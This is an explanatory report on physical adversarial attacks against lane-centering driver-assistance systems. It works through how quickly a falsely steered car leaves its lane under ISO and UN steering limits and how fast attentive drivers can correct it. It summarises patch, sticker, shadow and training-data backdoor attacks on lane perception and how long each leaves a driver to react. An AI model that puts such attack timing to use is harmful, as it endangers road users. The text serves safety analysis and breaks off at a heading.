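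Attacks on newer networks that plan the whole drive from camera images have had mixed results. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues attacked three research systems in a simulator. Some patches misled the network, but the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning then overrode its output. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch displayed on a phone screen shifted the steering of a physical test vehicle by an average of 10°. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four newer planners on recorded drives. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, but over the full set of drives one planner was barely affected. Patches can evidently still mislead modern systems, but it is much less clear how reliably they could push a current production car out of its lane.

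### Where the two sides part

Like Sato and colleagues, Tesla accepts that road markings can misdirect a car, and both start from a driver who is supposed to be watching. They disagree about whether that driver has time to correct the car. Sato and colleagues measured how long the car takes to reach a line, but safety depends on how long it takes to reach something it can hit, which varies with the road and the speed. Neither side measured how long an attentive driver needs to notice the movement and bring the car back. Tesla assumed that time was short enough, and Sato and colleagues took their figure from a handbook.

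A driver who could correct the car in one second when alert may need five after an uneventful hour on the motorway. How often drivers in real traffic could take over in time therefore depends on how many are paying attention at any given moment.

Even if better measurements settled all of this, people could still disagree about who should carry the risk. Suppose most drivers correct the car in time and a few do not. In its reply, Tesla puts the remaining risk on the driver, who agreed to supervise. Sato and colleagues treat it as a security flaw, which would make the manufacturer responsible for reducing it.

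## How much time a misdirected car leaves the driver

The time a driver has to take over depends on how sharply the false lane bends, how fast the car is going, how hard the system is allowed to steer, and how far the car can move sideways before it does harm.

### A false bend on a straight road

Suppose a car is driving down the middle of a straight lane at speed $v$ when the software starts to detect a bend. The curvature of a bend, $\kappa$, is one divided by its radius. If the car follows the false bend, its sideways acceleration is

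$$a = v^2\kappa$$

and the time it takes to move a distance $d$ sideways is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{v^2\kappa}} = \frac{1}{v}\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\kappa}}$$

A given false bend takes a car out of its lane at the same spot whatever its speed, so doubling the speed halves the time before it leaves. If the false bend has a radius of 300 metres and the car has the 0.735-metre margin that Sato and colleagues calculated for a highway lane, the car travels 21 metres before it reaches the line. That takes 1.4 seconds at 54 km/h, 1.05 seconds at 72 km/h and 0.70 seconds at 108 km/h.

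Speed only matters up to a point, though, because the required acceleration grows with the square of the speed. At 108 km/h the 300-metre bend already takes 3 m/s², the usual cap for lane centering. Above that speed the car can't turn sharply enough to follow the false bend, and the time to the line becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a_{\max}}}$$

With a cap, speed no longer appears in the formula, so at 144 km/h the car still takes 0.70 seconds to reach the line instead of 0.53 seconds.

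The cap applies above a speed of $\sqrt{a_{\max}/\kappa}$, which is lower for sharper bends. The printed patch that Sato and colleagues tested in miniature made the software command a steering-wheel angle of 24.5°. In a typical car, with a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and 2.7 metres between the axles, that angle produces a bend with a radius of about 95 metres, which reaches the cap at about 60 km/h. Motorway speeds are higher than this, so the cap determines how much time the driver gets against an attack that strong.

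### The limits in the rules

The 3 m/s² figure appears in ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014), a standard for lane-keeping assistance that comma.ai follows. Under the standard, sideways acceleration "shall" not exceed 3 m/s², while jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, "should" average no more than 5 m/s³ over half a second. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a system can exceed the jerk figure and still comply.

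ISO 11270 covers aids that help a driver who is steering, so it isn't really about lane centering either. ISO is now revising it, and the draft's scope excludes systems that reduce the work of steering through "sustained lateral control".

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, makes both limits binding on lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. The text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *ADR 90 01 consultation draft*, sets the maximum acceleration at 3 m/s² for cars at every speed and 2.5 m/s² for lorries and buses, and limits the half-second average of jerk to 5 m/s³. A car may exceed the maximum acceleration by 0.3 m/s² for up to two seconds, which is longer than a fast lane departure lasts. UNECE's newer Level 2 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, has a 3 m/s² cap and the same jerk limit.

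### A lane departure at the limits

The simple formula assumes that the full acceleration is there from the start. With jerk steady at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 3 m/s². During that time the car's sideways distance is

$$y(t) = \frac{5t^3}{6}$$

in metres. After 0.6 seconds the car has moved 18 centimetres and is drifting at 0.9 metres per second. If $s$ is the time since it reached the cap, the distance from then on is

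$$y = 0.18 + 0.9s + 1.5s^2$$

On the highway, the car reaches the line, 0.735 metres away, after 0.98 seconds. On the local road, the line is 0.285 metres away and the car reaches it after 0.70 seconds.

A driver who starts to correct at that moment is too late, because the car still has sideways speed to lose. If the driver's counter-steering pushes the car back at 3 m/s², the car goes on moving outwards for a distance equal to its sideways speed squared, divided by six. To keep it inside the line, the driver must act while

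$$y(t) + \frac{\dot{y}(t)^2}{6} \le d$$

where $\dot{y}$ is the sideways speed. The last moment to begin is about 0.78 seconds on the highway and 0.58 seconds on the local road.

These deadlines are too long, because they are calculated as if the car's acceleration reverses instantly. If the change from 3 m/s² outwards to 3 m/s² inwards takes 0.3 seconds, the highway deadline falls from 0.78 to about 0.64 seconds. Doubling the inward acceleration to 6 m/s², a violent swerve, would extend the deadline only from 0.78 to 0.85 seconds, even with an instant reversal.

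Switching the system off gives the driver little extra time. Suppose the driver brakes after 0.6 seconds, which turns off the steering assistance and lets the front wheels straighten. The car is still drifting at 0.9 metres per second and is 0.555 metres from the highway line, so it crosses the line about 0.6 seconds later. The driver has gained roughly a quarter of a second and must still steer back.

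The car drifts very little at first, when the driver most needs a sign that something is wrong. After 0.4 seconds, about half the time to the highway deadline, it has moved only five centimetres sideways.

The rules allow a somewhat faster departure, because they limit jerk as an average over half a second. In theory, acceleration could jump to 2.5 m/s² at once, stay there for half a second and then rise to 3 m/s². The car would then reach the highway line in 0.76 seconds and the local one in 0.48. No real steering system can change acceleration instantly, so the fastest departure a real car could make within the rules would take between these times and those for a steady build-up.

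This may also explain why comma.ai's *Safety* page gives 0.9 seconds as the time to move a car one metre. The company doesn't say how it got that figure, but it is close to the 0.88 seconds a jump takes, rather than the 1.10 seconds for a steady build-up, so it fits the looser reading of the jerk limit.

Lowering the cap would add less time than it seems, because the time depends on the square root of acceleration. With a cap of 1.5 m/s² and the same jerk, the car would reach the highway line in 1.14 seconds instead of 0.98. UN Regulation No. 79 already limits automatic lane changes to 1 m/s² on top of what the road's curve requires, but a cap of 1 m/s² would still give only 1.31 seconds. It would also stop the system from following many real bends, such as one with a 300-metre radius at 108 km/h.

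### Why one bad frame does almost nothing

The same arithmetic explains why an attack has to last. In the typical car described above, the 1.25° that OpenPilot could turn the steering wheel between two camera frames produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.22 m/s² at 72 km/h. Over the 50 milliseconds until the next frame, that moves the car

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.22 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.0003 \text{ metres}$$

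Sato and colleagues report that a single misread frame moves the car 0.3 millimetres sideways. It also leaves the car drifting at about one centimetre per second, which the steering can easily correct once the system reads the next frame correctly.

If the error persists, the wheel keeps turning, and the deviation grows roughly with the cube of time. At the same speed, ten bad frames in a row move the car about 9 centimetres, and twenty move it about 70 centimetres, more than 2,000 times as far as a single bad frame does. When good frames alternate with bad ones, the steering can turn back as fast as it turned away, so the car deviates little.

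An attack therefore has to keep disrupting lane detection for most of a second, and a car at 108 km/h travels up to 30 metres in that time. This is probably one reason the dirty road patch worked less often when Sato and colleagues shortened it from 36 metres to 12.

### How close the patch came to the limits

Half of the 80 scenarios in the patch study used the highway margin and half the local one, so a car steering steadily at the ISO limits would have needed 0.84 seconds on average. The patches took 0.886 to 0.903 seconds on average, about as fast as the limits allow. When Sato and colleagues added random errors to the simulated car's position to imitate the unpredictability of real driving, the averages fell to between 0.795 and 0.869 seconds.

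The close match is partly luck, because the limit that Sato and colleagues describe applied to how fast the steering wheel could turn, and the same turn produces more sideways acceleration at higher speeds. By the simple geometry used here, 25° per second gives a jerk of about 4 m/s³ at 72 km/h but about 9 m/s³ at 105 km/h, nearly twice what ISO recommends. A fixed limit on how fast the wheel turns therefore allows more abrupt sideways movement on fast roads, unless there is also a limit on acceleration.

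Both this geometry and the motion model that Sato and colleagues used for the 80 scenarios treat the tyres as rolling exactly where they point. Real tyres slip sideways a little, so at high speed a real car turns less sharply than the model predicts, and the study's highway times may be slightly too short. The error is probably small. In a driving simulator that models the tyres and road more fully, the car reached a barrier beside the line in 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.98 in the worked example.

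On the simulated local road, however, the car took 1.36 seconds to move about 0.55 metres and hit the truck. At the steering limits, it would have taken 0.88 seconds. A successful attack does not always use all the available steering, and here that would have given the driver almost half a second more to respond.

### A small heading error

Not every error produces a continuing bend. If the software detects a straight lane that points slightly the wrong way, the car turns a little and then drives straight, at an angle to the real lane. With a heading error of $\theta$ radians, the time to the line is about

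$$t = \frac{d}{v\theta}$$

A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) with a heading error of 1° drifts sideways at about 0.5 metres per second. It reaches the lane line on a highway in 1.4 seconds, or 2.8 seconds if the error is half a degree. These times leave out the moment the car takes to turn onto the wrong heading.

The driver can use almost all of that time. Correcting at 3 m/s² stops a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second in less than five centimetres, so a driver can wait as long as 1.3 seconds before starting to correct the 1° error. But the cap on sideways acceleration offers no protection once the car is pointing the wrong way, because a car driving straight isn't accelerating sideways. Doubling the car's speed always halves the time.

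Treating a false bend as a steady drift can lead to serious overestimates of the time left. The simplest ISO calculation of time to lane crossing divides the distance to the line by the current sideways speed, which works for a steady drift. In the worked example of the false bend, however, the car after 0.4 seconds is 0.68 metres from the line and moving sideways at only 0.4 metres per second. The calculation gives 1.7 seconds to the line, but the car will reach it in less than 0.6 seconds.

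### Other attacks on lane perception

Researchers have found many other ways to mislead a car about its lane, but they have rarely published deviation times that can be compared with those for the patch. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) opens with a survey of earlier work that lists shadows, tyre marks, traffic cones, and lanes projected by drones or shown on digital billboards, but gives no speeds or times for any of them. Earlier work on shadow attacks did vary the speed and found that drivers had less time when the car went faster, as the formula predicts for a car below the cap.

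At about 40 km/h, the speed of the Model S that Jing and colleagues tricked, a car following a false bend with a radius of 300 metres moves 0.735 metres sideways in 1.9 seconds. A line of stickers can bend more sharply, so the car can leave its lane quickly even at low speed. With a radius of 100 metres, the time falls to 1.1 seconds.

Lou and colleagues attacked software that builds a map of the road from several cameras as the car drives. A flashlight or a patterned patch at the roadside could make the software map a straight boundary where the road turned off, or place the start of a turn too early. In tests on recorded driving data, the planned path ran into a real road boundary in up to 27% of cases. They also fooled the software on a test vehicle at five sites, but we can't tell from a wrong map or a bad planned path how long a driver would have had to take over.

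An attack that hides a real bend differs from one that invents a false bend, because a limit on steering doesn't help when the car fails to steer. If a lane curves with a radius of 300 metres and the car goes straight at 108 km/h, it reaches the lane line in as little as 0.70 seconds. Real roads bend gradually at first, which adds some time, and a driver can see the bend coming.

Other recent work tests attacks only on single images. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack in which someone tampers with the training data so that ordinary traffic cones later make the network misplace the lane. The researchers photographed cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and the attack worked on 57 of 100 images. With simulated rain, blur or partly hidden cones, it worked on 45 to 49.

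It is hard to infer from that 57% failure rate how much danger a moving car faces, because a single bad frame has almost no effect. If each frame failed independently, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in 76,000. But consecutive frames look very alike, so a cone that causes one failure may well keep causing them. Only a test with the steering connected can settle this, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the need for such tests, on real hardware, as a central motivation for their work.

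### What the car reaches, and when

Sato and colleagues measured the distance to the lane line from the car's door mirrors, but the UN rules refer to a front tyre starting to cross the marking. Mirrors stick out roughly 15 centimetres on each side, so measuring from the tyres gives the driver about 0.07 seconds more on the highway.

Mole and colleagues used a more generous measure in their driving simulator. They treated the driver as a single point with no car around it, which they describe as practically similar to waiting until half the vehicle is over the boundary. For the same steering in a highway lane, this raises the time to lane crossing from 0.98 to 1.38 seconds. Comparisons between laboratory results and attacks have to allow for this 0.4-second difference.

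How soon a misdirected car crashes depends on its distance from something solid. The table below applies the steady build-up at the ISO limits to a car as wide as the one Sato and colleagues used, starting in the middle of its lane. The last column gives the latest moment when an instant correction of 3 m/s² would still prevent the crash.

| What the car reaches | Sideways distance | Time to reach it | Latest correction |
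|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line, local road | 0.285 m | 0.70 s | 0.58 s |
| Similar car in the middle of the next lane, local road | 0.57 m | 0.89 s | 0.72 s |
| Lane line, highway | 0.735 m | 0.98 s | 0.78 s |
| Half the car over the line, local road | 1.35 m | 1.23 s | 0.96 s |
| Similar car in the middle of the next lane, highway | 1.47 m | 1.27 s | 0.99 s |
| Half the car over the line, highway | 1.80 m | 1.38 s | 1.06 s |
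| Barrier behind a 3-metre shoulder, highway | 3.735 m | 1.87 s | 1.41 s |

The narrow local road is the worst case. Two cars centred in adjacent 2.7-metre lanes pass with only 57 centimetres between their mirrors, so an oncoming driver can be in danger less than 0.2 seconds after the misdirected car touches the line. On a highway with a wide, empty shoulder, the driver has almost twice as long to start correcting as they would if the lane line were the limit.

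Few cars keep exactly to the middle of the lane. A car that starts 30 centimetres closer to the highway line reaches it in 0.81 seconds, and its driver must begin correcting within 0.66 seconds.

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, as Sato and colleagues assumed, would miss every deadline in the table. A driver who needs exactly one second would meet only the last two. But these deadlines assume the hardest steady steering within the limits. With a heading error of 1° at 108 km/h, the car would take about seven seconds to reach the barrier behind the shoulder, so even the slower driver would have plenty of time.

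## How fast attentive drivers correct steering that fails without warning

When a car steers off course as hard as the rules allow, the driver has between 0.58 and 1.41 seconds to start correcting, depending on what is beside the lane. Several research teams have tested how quickly drivers who are watching the road respond to unwanted steering, mostly in simulators but once in real traffic.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) uses a German review of 160 sources on reaction times to estimate how quickly drivers respond to an urgent, surprising event. It gives 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering and 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking. These figures come from people who were steering by hand when the danger appeared, so a driver who is only supervising will probably be slower.

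### A silent drift in real traffic

The best evidence for the makers' position comes from BMW. For *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive a production car, modified to imitate a hands-free system, on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at a recommended 65 to 70 mph (about 105 to 113 km/h). Eight regularly used Level 2 systems and twelve had never used one. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder.

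Each driver experienced two drifts. The first came with an urgent request to take over. The second came two driving sections later, without warning. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and the shoulder was clear.

The researchers timed the reactions from video, which was missing for two drivers. They measured from the first sideways movement to the first steering input. Across both drifts, the 18 drivers took between 0.417 and 1.435 seconds. They were significantly slower when no warning came.

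Every driver brought the car back, though several cars crossed the line with one wheel. There were no crashes or near-crashes. The safety driver never had to act first, but sometimes helped steady the car afterwards, partly because some drivers steered back very hard.

Interviews afterwards showed that some drivers wrongly believed the car was responsible for the driving, or that it would always warn them in time, yet they had corrected the drift quickly. Witt and colleagues conclude that people respond instinctively to an immediate threat, whatever they believe about who is in charge. This helps the makers, because a driver who has misunderstood the manual can still be a good safeguard while looking at the road.

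It is less clear that these drivers would have coped with a strong attack. If the car steered at the limits, a driver with the fastest reaction time, 0.417 seconds, would meet every deadline, but one with the slowest, 1.435 seconds, would miss them all, including the 1.41 seconds allowed for a barrier behind a three-metre shoulder. The car would already be about two metres off course when the slowest driver began to steer. BMW's cars crossed the line by no more than a wheel, so they probably drifted more gently than a car steering at the limits.

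The drivers may also have reacted more slowly because the empty shoulder gave them room. In a follow-up study, BMW triggered drifts close to other objects and found significantly shorter reaction times, but Witt and colleagues do not say how much shorter.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Mole and colleagues studied how reaction time depends on the severity of the failure. Twenty students and staff at the University of Leeds sat in a fixed simulator with their hands resting loosely on a moving steering wheel. The simulated car drove itself round a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), and in each trial one of 28 kinds of steering failure made it drift off its path. In the most severe, the car stopped turning and would have left the road after 2.23 seconds, while in the mildest it would have taken almost 20 seconds to do so. The drivers' only job was to keep the car on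 the road, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

Without a distracting task, they took over before the car left its lane in every trial in which they took over at all. (In some of the mildest failures, the trial ended first.) On average, the time left at takeover followed a straight line:

$$T_T = 0.33 + 0.36\,T_F$$

Here $T_F$ is again the time to lane crossing when the failure begins, in seconds. The average reaction time is therefore

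$$RT = 0.64\,T_F - 0.33$$

For every extra second available, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept the other 0.36 seconds as a safety margin. The fitted line gives an average reaction time of 1.10 seconds for the most severe failure tested and 2.67 seconds when drivers had 4.68 seconds available.

The drivers in the second case were no less attentive. Mole and colleagues suggest that people respond to error that has built up over time, so a small drift has to last longer before they correct it. A slow reaction to a mild failure is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would respond to a violent one.

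*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern at motorway speed. Thirty drivers sat in a moving simulator at 70 mph with their hands off the wheel. Twelve times per driver, the automation switched itself off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2°, a change the researchers chose because it was hard to notice. No alarm sounded, but a dashboard display showed that the system was off. Drivers took an average of 1.52 seconds to resume control on curves and 2.41 seconds on straights.

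On the straights, the drivers had little reason to hurry. In a typical car at that speed, a steering-wheel angle of 0.2° produces a sideways acceleration of less than 0.1 m/s². The car would be only about 25 centimetres off course after 2.41 seconds and would need more than six seconds to get halfway over the line. On a curve, the car's heading soon stops matching the road, which gives the driver a clearer sign that something is wrong.

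Even so, at least half the car crossed a lane line in 50 of 356 failures. In 35 of these, drivers also had to find arrows on a touchscreen. The other 15 were about 8% of the failures in drives where the only extra task was to read roadside signs, which made drivers watch the road. Drivers reacted faster on curves, but 32 of the 50 crossings happened there because a late correction takes more steering on a curve.

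Mole and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Drivers left the road nine times after taking over, once with 0.9 seconds remaining when they took control. The researchers therefore counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. By that standard, their model predicts that the car will leave its lane in 1.3% of failures that give the driver two seconds, or 4.4% if the driver is also doing a listening task.

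About 61% of the variation in their results came from differences between trials by the same driver, and about 35% from differences between drivers. This is a problem for the override argument, because a carmaker can't make the safeguard reliable simply by finding or training good drivers if the same good driver is quick on one occasion and slow on another.

### Why the Leeds model stops short of a one-second attack

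It is tempting to put the time an attack leaves into the formula and read off how drivers would do. The results soon become implausible:

| Time to lane crossing when the failure begins | Average reaction the formula gives | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 2.01 s |
| 2.23 s (most severe failure tested) | 1.10 s | 1.13 s |
| 1.38 s (steering at the ISO limits, highway lane) | 0.55 s | 0.83 s |
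| 1.00 s | 0.31 s | 0.69 s |
| 0.52 s | 0 s | 0.52 s |

An average reaction of 0.31 seconds would be faster than the fastest of BMW's 18 drivers. At 0.52 seconds, the average driver would have to react at the moment the failure began. People need a minimum time to see a movement, decide that it is wrong and move their arms, but a straight line fitted to slower failures does not include that minimum.

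The failures were also much gentler than a strong attack would be. When the Leeds car stopped turning in the bend, it left its path with a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 m/s², roughly a quarter of the maximum allowed for lane centering.

If reactions stop getting faster at about 0.7 seconds, near the fast end of the range for ordinary driving, a driver facing a one-second failure has only 0.3 seconds left at takeover, less than the half-second that Mole and colleagues consider safe. The formula predicts 0.69 seconds left, which would be safe. It describes drivers well when they have two seconds or more, as in weak attacks and many ordinary errors, but it shouldn't be used to argue that people can cope with the fastest failures.

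### When every driver left the lane

The study by Paula and colleagues had the worst outcome. They had first driven a Tesla and a Volkswagen on a winding country road and found that, even without an attack, the cars could run wide in tight bends and enter the oncoming lane. The legal cap on sideways acceleration, which also slows down an attack, stopped the cars from turning sharply enough.

The researchers reproduced this fault in a moving simulator with 32 drivers. The car drove itself without error for 8.7 kilometres and then ran wide in a bend while another vehicle approached. One driver distrusted the system and steered through the bend manually. The other 31 all crossed the centre line and spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. The two vehicles would have met 2.75 seconds after the crossing, so a typical driver got back with about 0.8 seconds to spare.

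Paula and colleagues report a total reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, which is not comparable with BMW's figures because they started the clock when the front tyre reached the centre line, after the car had already been running wide, and stopped it when the driver had turned the wheel as far as they were going to. The range reflects uncertainty about the average, so individual drivers' times varied more widely. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to move a hand, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin turning it, and 0.65 seconds to complete the turn. They therefore began steering about 0.8 seconds after the car touched the line.

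Paula and colleagues chose this starting point because all 31 drivers said they realised they had to act when the car was close to the line or about to cross it. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the crossing, too late to have alerted them.

This may be the most worrying finding for the override argument, because drivers who treat the line as their cue to steer have already left the lane when they start correcting. In this bend, the car drifted outwards fairly slowly, which limited how far it left the lane. A car steering at the ISO limits on a highway would be moving sideways at about two metres per second when it crossed the line. If its driver waited for the line and then took another 0.8 seconds to respond, the car would be about 2.6 metres past the line before the correction began.

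Drivers probably won't wait that long in most attacks. Running slightly wide in a bend looks much like ordinary poor cornering, which people see every day, but a car has no obvious reason to veer off a straight road. Some of BMW's drivers did not wait for the line. Paula and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people are generally unsuitable for supervising these systems, because they tested only one kind of failure, in which the first clear sign of trouble came very late.

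Drivers may not correct a movement at all if they see an apparent reason for it. In a Virginia Tech test-track study, *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, a more highly automated car braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. The 36 participants tended to look at the box and let the car respond. They were right to do so, but an attacker could exploit the same tendency. A driver who has just noticed a large dirty patch might mistake the car's first movement for an attempt to avoid it. None of the experiments discussed here tested that possibility.

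Drivers seem to know how to correct the steering once they have decided to act. Of the 31 drivers in the bend, 30 only steered back, and the other steered and braked. In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason, and the driver had to press the accelerator to override it. Only seven of the 32 drivers did so, although half the participants had read instructions based on real manuals. Tesla's word "easily" describes overriding the steering much better than it describes overriding in general.

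### Hands on the wheel

In the bend study, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees when the car reached the line. The system allowed this for 15 seconds at a time before prompting them to touch the wheel. They needed 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start turning it, which is more than half of the 0.78 seconds available to keep a car in its highway lane at the steering limits. An earlier study cited by Paula and colleagues put the time at about 0.3 seconds.

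They estimate that without this step, a driver with hands on the wheel would need 0.84 to 1.20 seconds from the line to the full steering angle. They calculated this range instead of measuring it because only two drivers had their hands at the wheel.

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report commissioned by the German car industry association, is more reassuring. It combined four simulator studies with road tests and found that hands-free driving did not lengthen intervention times when a system reached its limits. A camera monitored where hands-free drivers were looking, and their attention to the road was similar to or better than that of drivers using a hands-on system. Hands-free drivers still needed time to put their hands back on the wheel, but better supervision could make up for that delay.

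These findings are compatible, because a driver who notices the drift half a second earlier can take 0.4 seconds to reach for the wheel and still start correcting sooner. This advantage shrinks as the failure gets faster, because there is less time to save by noticing it early. If an attack must be corrected within 0.78 seconds, a driver with hands in their lap would have about a third of a second to notice the movement and decide to act.

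BMW's drivers also had their hands off the wheel, and the fastest needed 0.417 seconds in all. They began steering almost as soon as their hands reached the wheel. So a very fast correction is possible when driving hands-free, but less likely.

Supervising also seems to slow drivers by more than the time it takes to reach for the wheel. In a simulator study by Shen and Neyens (2017), summarised by Paula and colleagues, a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane on a straight road. Drivers steering by hand responded in 0.69 seconds on average, while those using partial automation took 1.27 seconds. Even if every driver using automation had to reach for the wheel, that would explain only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds of the difference. The rest may be the extra time it takes to notice an error when someone or something else is steering.

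### Surprise and practice

An attack would surprise almost every driver, but drivers in these experiments usually had some idea that the automation might fail. Louw and colleagues told their drivers in writing that it might. Drivers in BMW's experiment had already experienced one drift before the one that came without warning. Each driver at Leeds completed 192 trials, and every trial contained a failure.

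Drivers resumed control faster with practice. In Louw and colleagues' simulator, the average time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 seconds at the third. Expectation shortens reactions in ordinary driving too. In the German review that Paula and colleagues used, braking reaction time is about 0.7 seconds when drivers expect to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when they are surprised.

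Mole and colleagues estimated how surprise might change their results. By an earlier estimate, drivers who had never been through a takeover were about a second slower than those who had. Adding that second to the model raised the predicted share of lane exits above 75% on two example roads where the car stops turning in a bend: a rural road with 1.6 seconds to the lane boundary and a motorway with 2.7 seconds.

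This result is best treated as a warning that the outcome is sensitive to small delays. Nobody measured the extra second in this setting, and the rural example is already faster than any failure tested. Louw and colleagues observed a smaller effect, about 0.64 seconds over three failures, although their drivers expected trouble from the start. But even half a second would matter a great deal when the deadline is about one second.

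The simulators may bias the results in either direction. The Leeds car had no motion and no engine or road noise, so drivers couldn't feel the drift and may have noticed it later than they would on the road. But they had no traffic to watch and little else to look at, so they may also have noticed it sooner. Louw and colleagues accept that drivers might be more responsive to a real threat than they were in the simulator.

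Some evidence suggests that simulators exaggerate the problems that follow a takeover. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 drivers take over a real car on a test track and then steer between cones. None crashed, and they began steering no later than when they had been driving themselves. But they got a warning 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, so the study is better evidence of how well people drive after a takeover than of how quickly they notice a silent failure.

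None of these experiments put an attentive but unsuspecting driver on a real road in a car that suddenly steered as hard as the rules allow. Such a test would be difficult to run safely, and BMW's researchers clearly took care to avoid one.

### The 2.72-second average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers a much larger body of research. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the average takeover time across its 129 studies was 2.72 seconds. That average gives very little support to the slower estimate, the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues assumed, even though the two figures are close.

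Like most takeover research, these studies mainly tested drivers who had been warned. The average also combines tasks too different for it to describe any one of them. Some drivers had to put down phones or look up from games, and others had no reason to hurry. In one study, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

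The time available affects these results as strongly as it did at Leeds. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues describe, found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Liang and colleagues also cite the finding that drivers generally take longer when they have more time. These studies measure in large part how long people choose to take, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

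The set of 129 studies also excludes any that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so it doesn't cover people who use Autosteer as Tesla instructs. Almost all the studies used simulators.

The comparisons within the review are more useful than its average. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, when they were not using a handheld device or doing a visual task, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. An attentive driver in a sudden attack faces an urgent situation without distraction, but has not practised and gets no alert.

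Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could take much longer than the average to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also note that the review measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they did it.

### Whether 2.5 seconds is too long

An average of 2.5 seconds is too long for an attentive driver facing an urgent failure. None of BMW's drivers needed more than 1.435 seconds. In the crosswind study, drivers using partial automation averaged 1.27 seconds. Louw and colleagues' drivers averaged 1.49 seconds when they were only watching the road, even though the failures were hard to notice. (The paper's text gives this figure for drivers doing the touchscreen task, but it also says the task slowed drivers, so the two averages must have been swapped.) A reasonable estimate of the time to the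 first steering input is 1 to 1.5 seconds for someone who is watching the road but not expecting trouble.

Some attentive drivers will be slower than that. The standard deviation in the crosswind study was 0.61 seconds, so 2.5 seconds is about two standard deviations above the mean. Reaction times also have a long tail on the slow side, so perhaps a few drivers in a hundred would need at least 2.5 seconds. The 2.5-second figure is defensible as an allowance for slow drivers, but Sato and colleagues used it as an average, which makes attentive drivers look less capable than they are.

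The driver's correction matters most against weaker attacks. The six-piece patch took an average of 1.63 seconds to bring the car to the line, so a driver would have to start correcting within about 1.5 seconds if the car's sideways acceleration is steady. Many attentive drivers would manage that, although a gentler drift would also make them slower to react. An attack that takes two seconds to bring the car to the line still counts as a success under the 2.5-second rule, but most attentive drivers would already be steering back by then.

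Even with a better estimate of reaction time, drivers couldn't keep the car in its lane against the strongest patches, which took about 0.9 seconds to push it out. At the steering limits, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds could still avoid a barrier behind a three-metre shoulder, but only the quicker drivers in BMW's range would avoid a car in the next lane. BMW's follow-up suggests that people react faster when something solid is close, but nearly all of them would have to react in well under a second to reliably avoid a car in the next lane.

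## How attentive drivers are while the car steers

A reaction time of 1 to 1.5 seconds applies to a driver who is watching the road when the car steers wrong. BMW's researchers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive. A patch on the road affects anyone who drives over it, attentive or not, so whether drivers can take over in time also depends on what they do during the hours when the car steers correctly.

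### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that engineers of industrial plants automate the work they understand and leave a person to watch for everything else. That person gets little practice, spends long periods watching while nothing happens, and then has to step in when the work is hardest. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues apply the idea to cars, saying that the better the automation, the less attentive drivers are and the less capable they are of resuming control. They cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies from process control, aviation and similar work, which found that operators with more automation did better at routine tasks but had more trouble recovering when something went wrong.

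One difficulty is vigilance, the ability to sustain attention over a long period. The Department for Transport's 2026 review describes a simulator experiment in which drivers had to tell hazardously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Drivers using Level 2 automation got worse at this as the drive went on, and they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there. Vigilance also fell during manual driving, but by less.

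Drivers may also relax because doing so usually causes no harm. Suppose a driver notices 1,000 slightly odd steering movements, and the steering is correct in 999 of them. A driver who grabbed the wheel every time would intervene needlessly 999 times to correct one error, so it is reasonable to wait a moment and see. Waiting becomes even more reasonable if engineers make the system ten times more reliable. It is dangerous only when the one real error leaves less than a second to correct it.

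Drivers who decide that the car needs less watching should change their behaviour as soon as they switch the system on, whereas fading vigilance alone would leave them attentive at first and less so as the trip went on.

### Where drivers look

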